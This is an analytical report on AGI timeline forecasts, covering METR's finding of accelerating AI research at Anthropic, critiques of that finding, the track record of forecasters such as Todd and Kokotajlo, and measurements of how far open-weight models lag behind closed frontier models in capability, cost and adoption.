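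The filtering is also fragile. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so the filtered forecast rests on fewer than 4% of that version's runs. A result this unexpected might mean that AI is advancing faster than the model allowed, but it also makes a measurement error more likely. When the group added a second condition, that the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

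In the typical future that survives the first filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR's November evaluations give some reason to doubt that. In one of them, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. This is only one kind of research task, and METR tested public models rather than the stronger ones inside the companies. But designing a good evaluation takes the kind of judgement that AI typically already has in these futures.

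Lifland and colleagues acknowledge many of the weak points. They published quickly because of the urgency and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. They accept that staff reports may be too optimistic. They also tried to work out why their model had failed to predict METR's result, but reached no strong conclusion. This is a good reason to have less confidence in the 2027 date than the several similar dates suggest, since the model could fail again for reasons its builders don't understand, making the date either too early or too late.

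Other readers drew different conclusions from the same report. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Davidson, whose toy model is on the group's list, moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating after that. He is less bullish than the AI Futures Project and thinks it "could still go either way".

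### Reasons to expect slower progress

Davidson's main doubt is about computing power. Anthropic's acceleration came without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour is nearly useless without more computing power. It doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Researchers who think ten times faster still have to wait for their experiments to run. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, so a company could not discover them by doing more small runs.

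METR looked for limits on the acceleration of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. According to Davidson, METR was not confident about this, the conclusion covered only the next twelve months, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. So a shortage of computing power probably won't stop the acceleration in 2027, but it could still prevent the runaway growth that some people expect afterwards.

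A related argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. Companies can multiply their spending on it quickly while that spending is small, but once it takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as their total computing power. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that horizons would stop growing tenfold a year and slow down in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown hasn't appeared yet, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase each year. It could still come in 2027, which would move forecasts towards the seven-month column of the table above.

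Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's November results fit that pattern. The models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks. However, Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. The evidence suggests that models' judgement lags, but it is less clear that the lag will last.

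AI performs worse on companies' real work than on automatically scored tasks, as we would expect if automatic scoring overstates its ability. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's longest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares horizons at 80% reliability, where the gap is wider. Naam calculates that horizons inferred from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes or less. He also finds that this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the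 forecasts predicted.

Naam's article responds to several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The second objection could explain a good deal. If more than one research task in five has no solution, no agent can reach 80%. OpenAI's figures somewhat fit this explanation, because success falls only slowly between 12-minute and three-hour tasks, as it would if many failures had little to do with length. The growth rate is harder to explain away, although four months is a short period.

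His criticism most weakens forecasts that treat METR's horizons as a measure of real work. It weakens the AI Futures Project's November update less, because that update rests mainly on how much faster research is going. But OpenAI's figures are still hard to reconcile with the 2027 date. Agents working alone at OpenAI, one of the three leading companies, fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person a morning. To meet that date, they would have to become more valuable than the entire research staff within about a year.

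AI may also remain weak at learning on the job. METR's comparison of its tasks to a freelancer's work favors AI, because a freelancer who stays for a year gets to know the code, the colleagues and the mistakes that others have already made. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. An agent that can't do this starts each project like a new hire unless someone supplies the background, and a month-long task can depend on what a person learned in the first week. Companies can partly compensate by giving agents written notes and retraining models often. Both are easier in software, where most of the work leaves a written record, than in jobs where people learn much of what they know by talking to one another.

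## How reliable the forecasts have been

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, because AGI hasn't arrived. Weather forecasters get results every day, so anyone can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. AGI will arrive once at most, and even the years that pass without it are weak evidence about which forecasts are better. Suppose a bold forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a cautious forecaster gave it 5%. If the year ends without AGI, the odds shift towards the cautious forecaster by a factor of only 1.9, because the cautious forecaster gave that outcome a 95% chance and the bold one gave it 50%. That is about as strong as the evidence that a coin has two heads after it lands heads once.

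But the same people have also made shorter-term forecasts about benchmark scores, company revenue and the use of AI at work, and many of those can now be checked.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts, including several of his own. In March 2025 he had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. That August he joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and began making formal forecasts.

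| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April or May 2026 |
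| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers' median in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

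All of these forecasts underestimated progress. Todd's figures for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did. The general public and superforecasters underestimated progress about equally, and AI experts underestimated it by less. More recent information didn't improve forecasts of the time horizon much. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert and superforecaster expected about three and a half hours by the end of December. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

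Mathematics was the largest miss. Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of it happening that year at 5%. An event with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so this miss alone doesn't prove that they forecast badly, though it looks worse alongside the other misses.

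Todd blames two mistakes for the errors in his early forecasts. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misread benchmark scores. If a score doubles in each period, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If the score starts at 2%, someone who expects it to gain two points each period will predict 12% after five periods, but doubling gives 64%.

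The first of these mistakes affects how we should read the whole table. If the fast trend had ended in 2025, most of the forecasts would have looked reasonable or even too bold. Instead it continued, raising the benchmark scores, the time horizon and the revenue together. Because the seven misses largely share this cause, they are much weaker evidence of a general bias towards caution than seven unrelated misses would be.

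The benchmarks used to measure AI progress can also be unreliable. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, which makes high scores on it harder to trust. However, AI has now solved hundreds of previously open mathematical problems, whose answers could not have been leaked.

Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and it has. His one forecast that may prove too high is a median of $225 billion for the frontier companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026.

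### The older record

Some earlier forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025. The median respondent expected a top FrontierMath score of 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Its FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's for the end of 2026, so at least some people had expected the fast progress.

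The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, allows a longer test. It asked 352 experts when AI would reach each of 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the experts' forecasts in 2023 and judged that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". So experts don't always err in the direction they did in 2025 and 2026.

Famous predictions have more often given dates that were too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website by AI Forecast Ledger, had judged five predictions by August 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which favours bold ones. Todd found that what company leaders said would happen in six months usually took between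 six and 18 months. This finding is more useful because it suggests how to correct their forecasts.

The other two misses were about jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. Together with Todd's results, these misses suggest that forecasters have recently underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and that prominent people have overestimated how soon it would replace workers.

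The best-known review of AGI forecasts is by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who in 2015 examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, Armstrong and Sotala found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked, though the data were limited.

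Some recent forecasts break from the habit that Armstrong and Sotala described, in which people always place AGI about the same number of years away and the date keeps receding. The Metaculus median fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to seven years away in early 2026, and some laboratory leaders now expect AGI within three. These forecasts may still be wrong, but for other reasons. LEAP's experts do fit the old pattern, since their conditional median of 2050 is 24 years away.

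### Daniel Kokotajlo's dates

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has an unusually good record on the near future. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged almost entirely right. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China about a year and a half later than they came, and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy about three years later than it came. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the judgement is a friendly one.

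His dates for AGI have changed much more. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them up to January 2026, and the group's later updates list the newer ones.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Even odds by | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | AGI | 2029 | |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | Colleagues' argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
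| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | Progress had been slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | AGI | About mid-2029 | Time horizons were growing faster |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

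Between December 2022 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his median forecast for AGI back by more than three years, so it was about five years away at both dates. Within another ten months his forecast had returned to 2027, at least for the automation of AI research.

Forecasters gave reasons for most of their revisions, which is some evidence of learning. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He based the new doubling time on measurements but the new requirement on his impression of one model, so a weaker model next quarter could lead him to raise it again.

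Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also estimated how fast events are moving compared with their scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with newer data, their range was 70 to 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They were grading their own work, but they recorded clear misses. For instance, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, and surveys didn't show the predicted rise in public concern about AI.

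Kokotajlo's early revisions look like learning. His median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022, and progress since then has fit 2027 far better than 2070. His later swings of about three years in each direction are less surprising, since he and his colleagues have described themselves throughout as highly uncertain about the year. New evidence prompted these swings, but a reversal within a year suggests that each piece of evidence deserved less weight than it got. The return to 2027 depends heavily on a single report, so it could also reverse.

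His co-author Eli Lifland changed his forecast even more abruptly. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and a 10% chance by June 2027. In November he joined his colleagues in forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

### Why a good short record may not carry over

Forecasters can learn from many questions like "Will an AI score above 90% on this test by December?", which have clear answers and near deadlines, but AGI has a vague definition and no earlier cases. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters know how to forecast, and that there is no evidence on which skill matters more for predicting AGI. In a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity's survival, the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured debate.

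AI progress may be hard to forecast even over short periods. Alexander notes that the best AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that both keep underestimating AI progress. Some of the experts he consulted deny that their methods are at fault. They have a reasonable case if the errors of the last two years all came from one unexpected acceleration.

Someone could also predict the automation of AI research correctly and still be wrong about AGI. Tadepalli (2026) observes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people with long timelines usually doubt the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman performance at everything else. They expect it to be slow because AI companies would have to collect data from many other kinds of work. METR's report on Anthropic has no evidence about that step, so it gives these people little reason to change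 their minds.

Forecasters who share information also make the same errors. In 2025, many people in the industry hoped that training AI on mathematics and code would make it equally good at messier work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that this didn't happen as they had hoped, and enthusiasm faded. In November 2026, METR's report led many people to revise their forecasts at once, this time mostly towards earlier dates.

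If the report is wrong, everyone who relied on it will have erred in the same direction. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed its findings, now doubts that AI's help explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, because METR did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become faster has reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls that reported speed-ups of up to twelvefold. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier models instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't exact, because the OpenAI figure comes from a different company and leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

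A forecast can change what it predicts. Moore's Law began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly chips improved. Chipmakers then planned around it, because any company that fell behind it would lose to its competitors. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI may work the same way, by attracting money and talent to the companies trying to build it.

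Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 frightened governments into pausing development, it would be wrong because people had believed it. Since August, the AI Futures Project has dealt with this by forecasting only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. That makes the forecasts clearer but harder to check, because after a pause nobody could tell whether they had been right.

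### What a decision-maker can rely on

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues rated common signals for robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. They gave three signals a high rating: growth in computing power, investment in AI, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They gave a medium rating to the continued link between larger training runs and better models, and a low rating to specific dates for AGI and forecasts of AI's economic impact.

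By that standard, the high rating for the movement of forecasts seems generous, since forecasters react to the same events and to one another. The low rating for specific dates is easier to defend. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead used the same model to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. Their medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and the years by which they were 90% sure it would arrive ranged from 2030 to 2070.

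Decision-makers can reasonably conclude that forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do within a year or two. That alone doesn't justify moving the dates in current forecasts earlier. Todd says he corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards, and the AI Futures Project has already shortened its timelines, so a further correction would count the same errors twice.

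Informed people's forecasts still differ widely. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November 2026, is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher with longer timelines. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median for full automation was 2040. Even a planner who trusts Erdil must prepare for a one-in-five chance of such AI within about two years, while Kokotajlo's estimate still leaves a substantial chance that it takes longer.

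## How frontier capability spreads, and how fast

Whenever AGI arrives, it will not reach everyone at once. A new capability usually appears first in a model that only its developer can use, then in a product that anyone can pay for. Some months later, another developer publishes an open-weight model that matches it, and eventually a much smaller model does the same on hardware a household could buy. Making the capability part of everyday work takes longest.

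| Step | Delay measured so far |
|---|---|
| From inside the laboratory to public access | At least four months for OpenAI's o3 |
| From public access to a matching open-weight model | Two to ten months, depending on the method |
| From public access to a matching model on one gaming graphics card | Six to 16 months |
| From public access to routine use at work | Years |

Companies rarely disclose when a model first worked, so the first delay is the hardest to measure. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. OpenAI must have had the model for some time before announcing it, though it may have kept improving the model until April. Most models in the same data were released on the day they were announced, so their dates don't show how long they had existed.

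The best models that a gaming graphics card can run are about a year behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from six to 12 months earlier. Newer scores suggest a similar lag. Alibaba's small Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, scores 145.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.6 in March 2025. The Qwen model has an eightieth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so with the same compression it takes up about 17.5 gigabytes. Its score is uncertain, so the true lag could be anything from eight to 16 months. Small models are also often tuned to particular benchmarks, which would make the lag on real work longer.

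### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI's main estimate is that open-weight models lag closed models, which people can use only through their developers, by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It then averaged the time between the two dates. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

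The estimated lag depends heavily on what "not clearly better" means. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score must instead be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six. For example, the best open model at the end of May was Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score more than six months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

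The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka counts the days from when a public closed model first matched or beat an open model's score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A model's lag is therefore shortest on its release day, and a daily average will usually be longer. Release-day lags also vary widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175. Without the Chinese developers, the current lag would be about six months.

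The choice of tests affects the measured lag even more. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several new scores on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The latest lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't normally see.

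Open-weight developers probably train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American ones do, because they need to appear close to the frontier to attract money and users. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too short for this reason.

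But the private figure may be too long. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Four of the eight private benchmarks also have leaks that could favour closed models. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in the two FrontierMath tests, and testers send the questions from the two ARC-AGI tests to the closed companies' servers. The method also counts the age of every gap that a new open model closes, so it recorded a ten-month gap for Kimi K2.5 although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier.

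Evidence from real use suggests that public benchmark scores overstate the capability of open models. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, as Willison recorded. But the model came 13th on Agent Arena, which assessed it using more than 17,500 real user sessions, according to 问舟. That ranking can't be converted into months of lag, but the model is probably further behind than the index implies.

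The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and found one of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a cyber lag of four to seven months. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks, though AISI has fewer tests of that kind and treats them as weaker evidence.

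Finally, lag measured in months is unreliable when the frontier is moving slowly. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was three and a half months behind by its ECI score. On four benchmarks, the research firm SemiAnalysis matched it with GPT-4o, which was then seven and a half months old. The Intelligence Index puts it level with Claude 3 Opus, 9.8 months behind (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus differ by only about two ECI points but came out two and a half months apart, so a small disagreement about DeepSeek-V3's score changes its lag by months.

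| Measurement | When | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, averaged over every day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Intelligence Index, on release day | 3.4 months |
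| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

A planner could reasonably assume that open models lag by three to four months on work that resembles public benchmarks and by six to ten on unfamiliar or difficult work. It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months, and *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag had grown since DeepSeek-R1. But AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Extrapolating a shrinking lag to zero has not worked well. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open models would have caught up by the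 day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### Cheaper training and bigger budgets

Followers can keep reaching old frontiers without ever reaching the current one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) computing operations, where f_h depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Together,

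p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). A given amount of money also buys better performance, including for the developers who spend the most (the performance effect). The biggest spender therefore gets a new capability first. A mid-sized company can afford it some time later, and an individual later still, by which time the biggest spender has something better.

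The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these make a given result about 3.6 times cheaper each year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which is about 3.8 times cheaper each year. If the 3.6 rate also held for language models, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023, as GPT-4's reportedly did, would cost about $2 million in 2026.

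The leaders lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more spending barely improves them, and everyone else can catch up. Many office tasks probably have a similar ceiling, since a correctly filed invoice can't get much better. Research has no obvious ceiling, so access to the best model should matter there for longer.

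Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone's spending stays constant, then consider what happens if the leaders spend more. They have done so on an enormous scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that this spending is growing fourfold each year. A developer with a fixed budget gets 3.6 times as much out of it each year. If the budget also quadruples, the figure is about 14 times. (Some of Anthropic's money presumably pays for serving customers rather than training, so this overstates the difference.)

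On this reasoning, the open-weight lag should be growing steadily, but it has not clearly done so. Interconnects describes this as surprising, given how much more computing power the closed laboratories have. Open-weight developers have raised their budgets. They also use distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), though Interconnects questions whether distillation is decisive.

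Some open-weight developers also seem to need very little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the ECI with about 1/86 of the computing. The Grok estimate is speculative, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. But if better algorithms halve the computing needed every nine months, they would cut it by only about 40% in the six and a half months between the two releases, so Moonshot must also have gained from something else.

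Most people never need to train a model, because once one developer has paid for training and published the weights, everyone else can skip that cost. The access effect therefore determines how many developers could publish a model at a given capability level, and the public needs only one of them to do it.

### What it costs to use the same capability

Users usually pay by the token to run a model. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to Epoch AI, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, although the drop varied greatly between tasks.

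AISI's cyber tests give newer figures for the cost of a whole task, which is more useful than the price per token because one model may need many more tokens than another. AISI compared pairs of models, one closed and one open, on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The gap was much smaller in the other pair, where Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

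The discount is smaller for the newest models. Willison lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model isn't cheap to run, even if its weights are public. The large savings come later, when a smaller or more efficient model reaches the same level, so people who can wait half a year often get a capability for a small fraction of its original price.

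### A constant lag when progress speeds up

How much capability the open-weight lag represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year. If L is the lag in months and v is the yearly pace, the gap in points is

gap = v × L/12

A four-month lag equals a gap of about 4.7 points when progress is 14 points a year (14 × 4/12). If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the same lag equals a gap of about 9.3 points.

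| Pace of the frontier | Gap after a 4-month lag | Gap after a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4.7 points | 7 points |
| 28 points a year | 9.3 points | 14 points |
| 140 points a year | 47 points | 70 points |

Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, though, rather than 4.7, mainly because the two figures reflect different ways of handling uncertainty in the scores. The four-month lag used to calculate the 4.7 counts an open model as level with any closed model that isn't clearly better, even if the open model's best-estimate score is a few points lower. The 8-point figure includes those few points. With the stricter six-month lag, the formula gives 7 points, at the edge of Epoch AI's range of 7 to 11. Faster progress early in 2026 doesn't explain the difference. In the data behind the estimate, the best closed score rose from 154.2 on 11 December 2025 to 159.4 on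 23 April 2026, which is still about 14 points a year. The frontier also moves in jumps when companies release models, so multiplying an average lag by an average pace will never give exactly the measured gap.

If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models are already improving at about the doubled pace, though METR found a smaller speed-up across all developers. During a takeoff, progress could be much faster. At ten times the recent pace, four months would be worth 47 points. For comparison, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, so the whole advance between them was 48 points. People limited to open-weight models would be about as far behind the leader as GPT-4 is behind today's best public model, although the lag in months had not changed. (Epoch AI revises the scale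 as it adds results, and nobody knows whether a point will mean the same at much higher scores, so this is only a rough comparison.)

If followers mainly copy the leaders, the gap between them could stay constant in points rather than in months. An 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months when progress is 14 points a year, but only three weeks when it is 140. But followers still have to buy chips, complete training runs and test the results, and a competitor's faster research doesn't speed up any of that. They also have to be able to see what the leaders are doing in order to copy it.

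I expect the lag to grow during a takeoff if the leading company keeps its best models to itself. Its researchers would have help from AI that nobody else could use, and followers would have no outputs from those models to distil. Pilz and colleagues briefly note that leaders could use capable models as automated workers to improve their own chips and algorithms. The time a model spends inside the company also adds to the lag. Four months in-house followed by a four-month open-weight lag amounts to 9.3 points at the recent pace and 18.7 at twice that pace. The length of the lag matters both to people who worry about the leader's power and to those who want to use the time to prepare defences.

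### Available long before it is widely used

People adopt AI much more slowly than developers copy it. At the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's launch, workers used AI to help with 5.7% of their tasks, although nearly every office worker with an internet connection could have used it. The count of more than a billion AI users includes people who ask a chatbot one question a week.

Some professions have moved faster. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use the models for tasks such as literature reviews, writing and coding. The count probably misses many biologists who use a chatbot without mentioning it, and it doesn't measure how much of their work the models do.

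Slow organisations are only part of the explanation, because there are still many jobs the models can't do. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate the organisation's work. If an organisation that studies AI can't yet hand over its work, it isn't surprising that a hospital or a law firm hasn't.

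Open-weight models also don't win over a closed model's users just by matching its score. Interconnects finds closed models more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores, and expects them to dominate as direct assistants to knowledge workers, who constantly bring new problems. It expects open models to spread mainly in repetitive automation, where a company can test one task thoroughly and then run it cheaply millions of times. Interconnects also noted that adoption among open models was heavily concentrated in 2025.

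If AGI is two or three years away, slow adoption limits what publishing models can achieve by then. A developer can make a model available to everyone within a day, but people would take longer to learn to use it, and at anything like the recent pace of adoption, most work would be unchanged when AGI arrives.

### What lasts after the model is out of date

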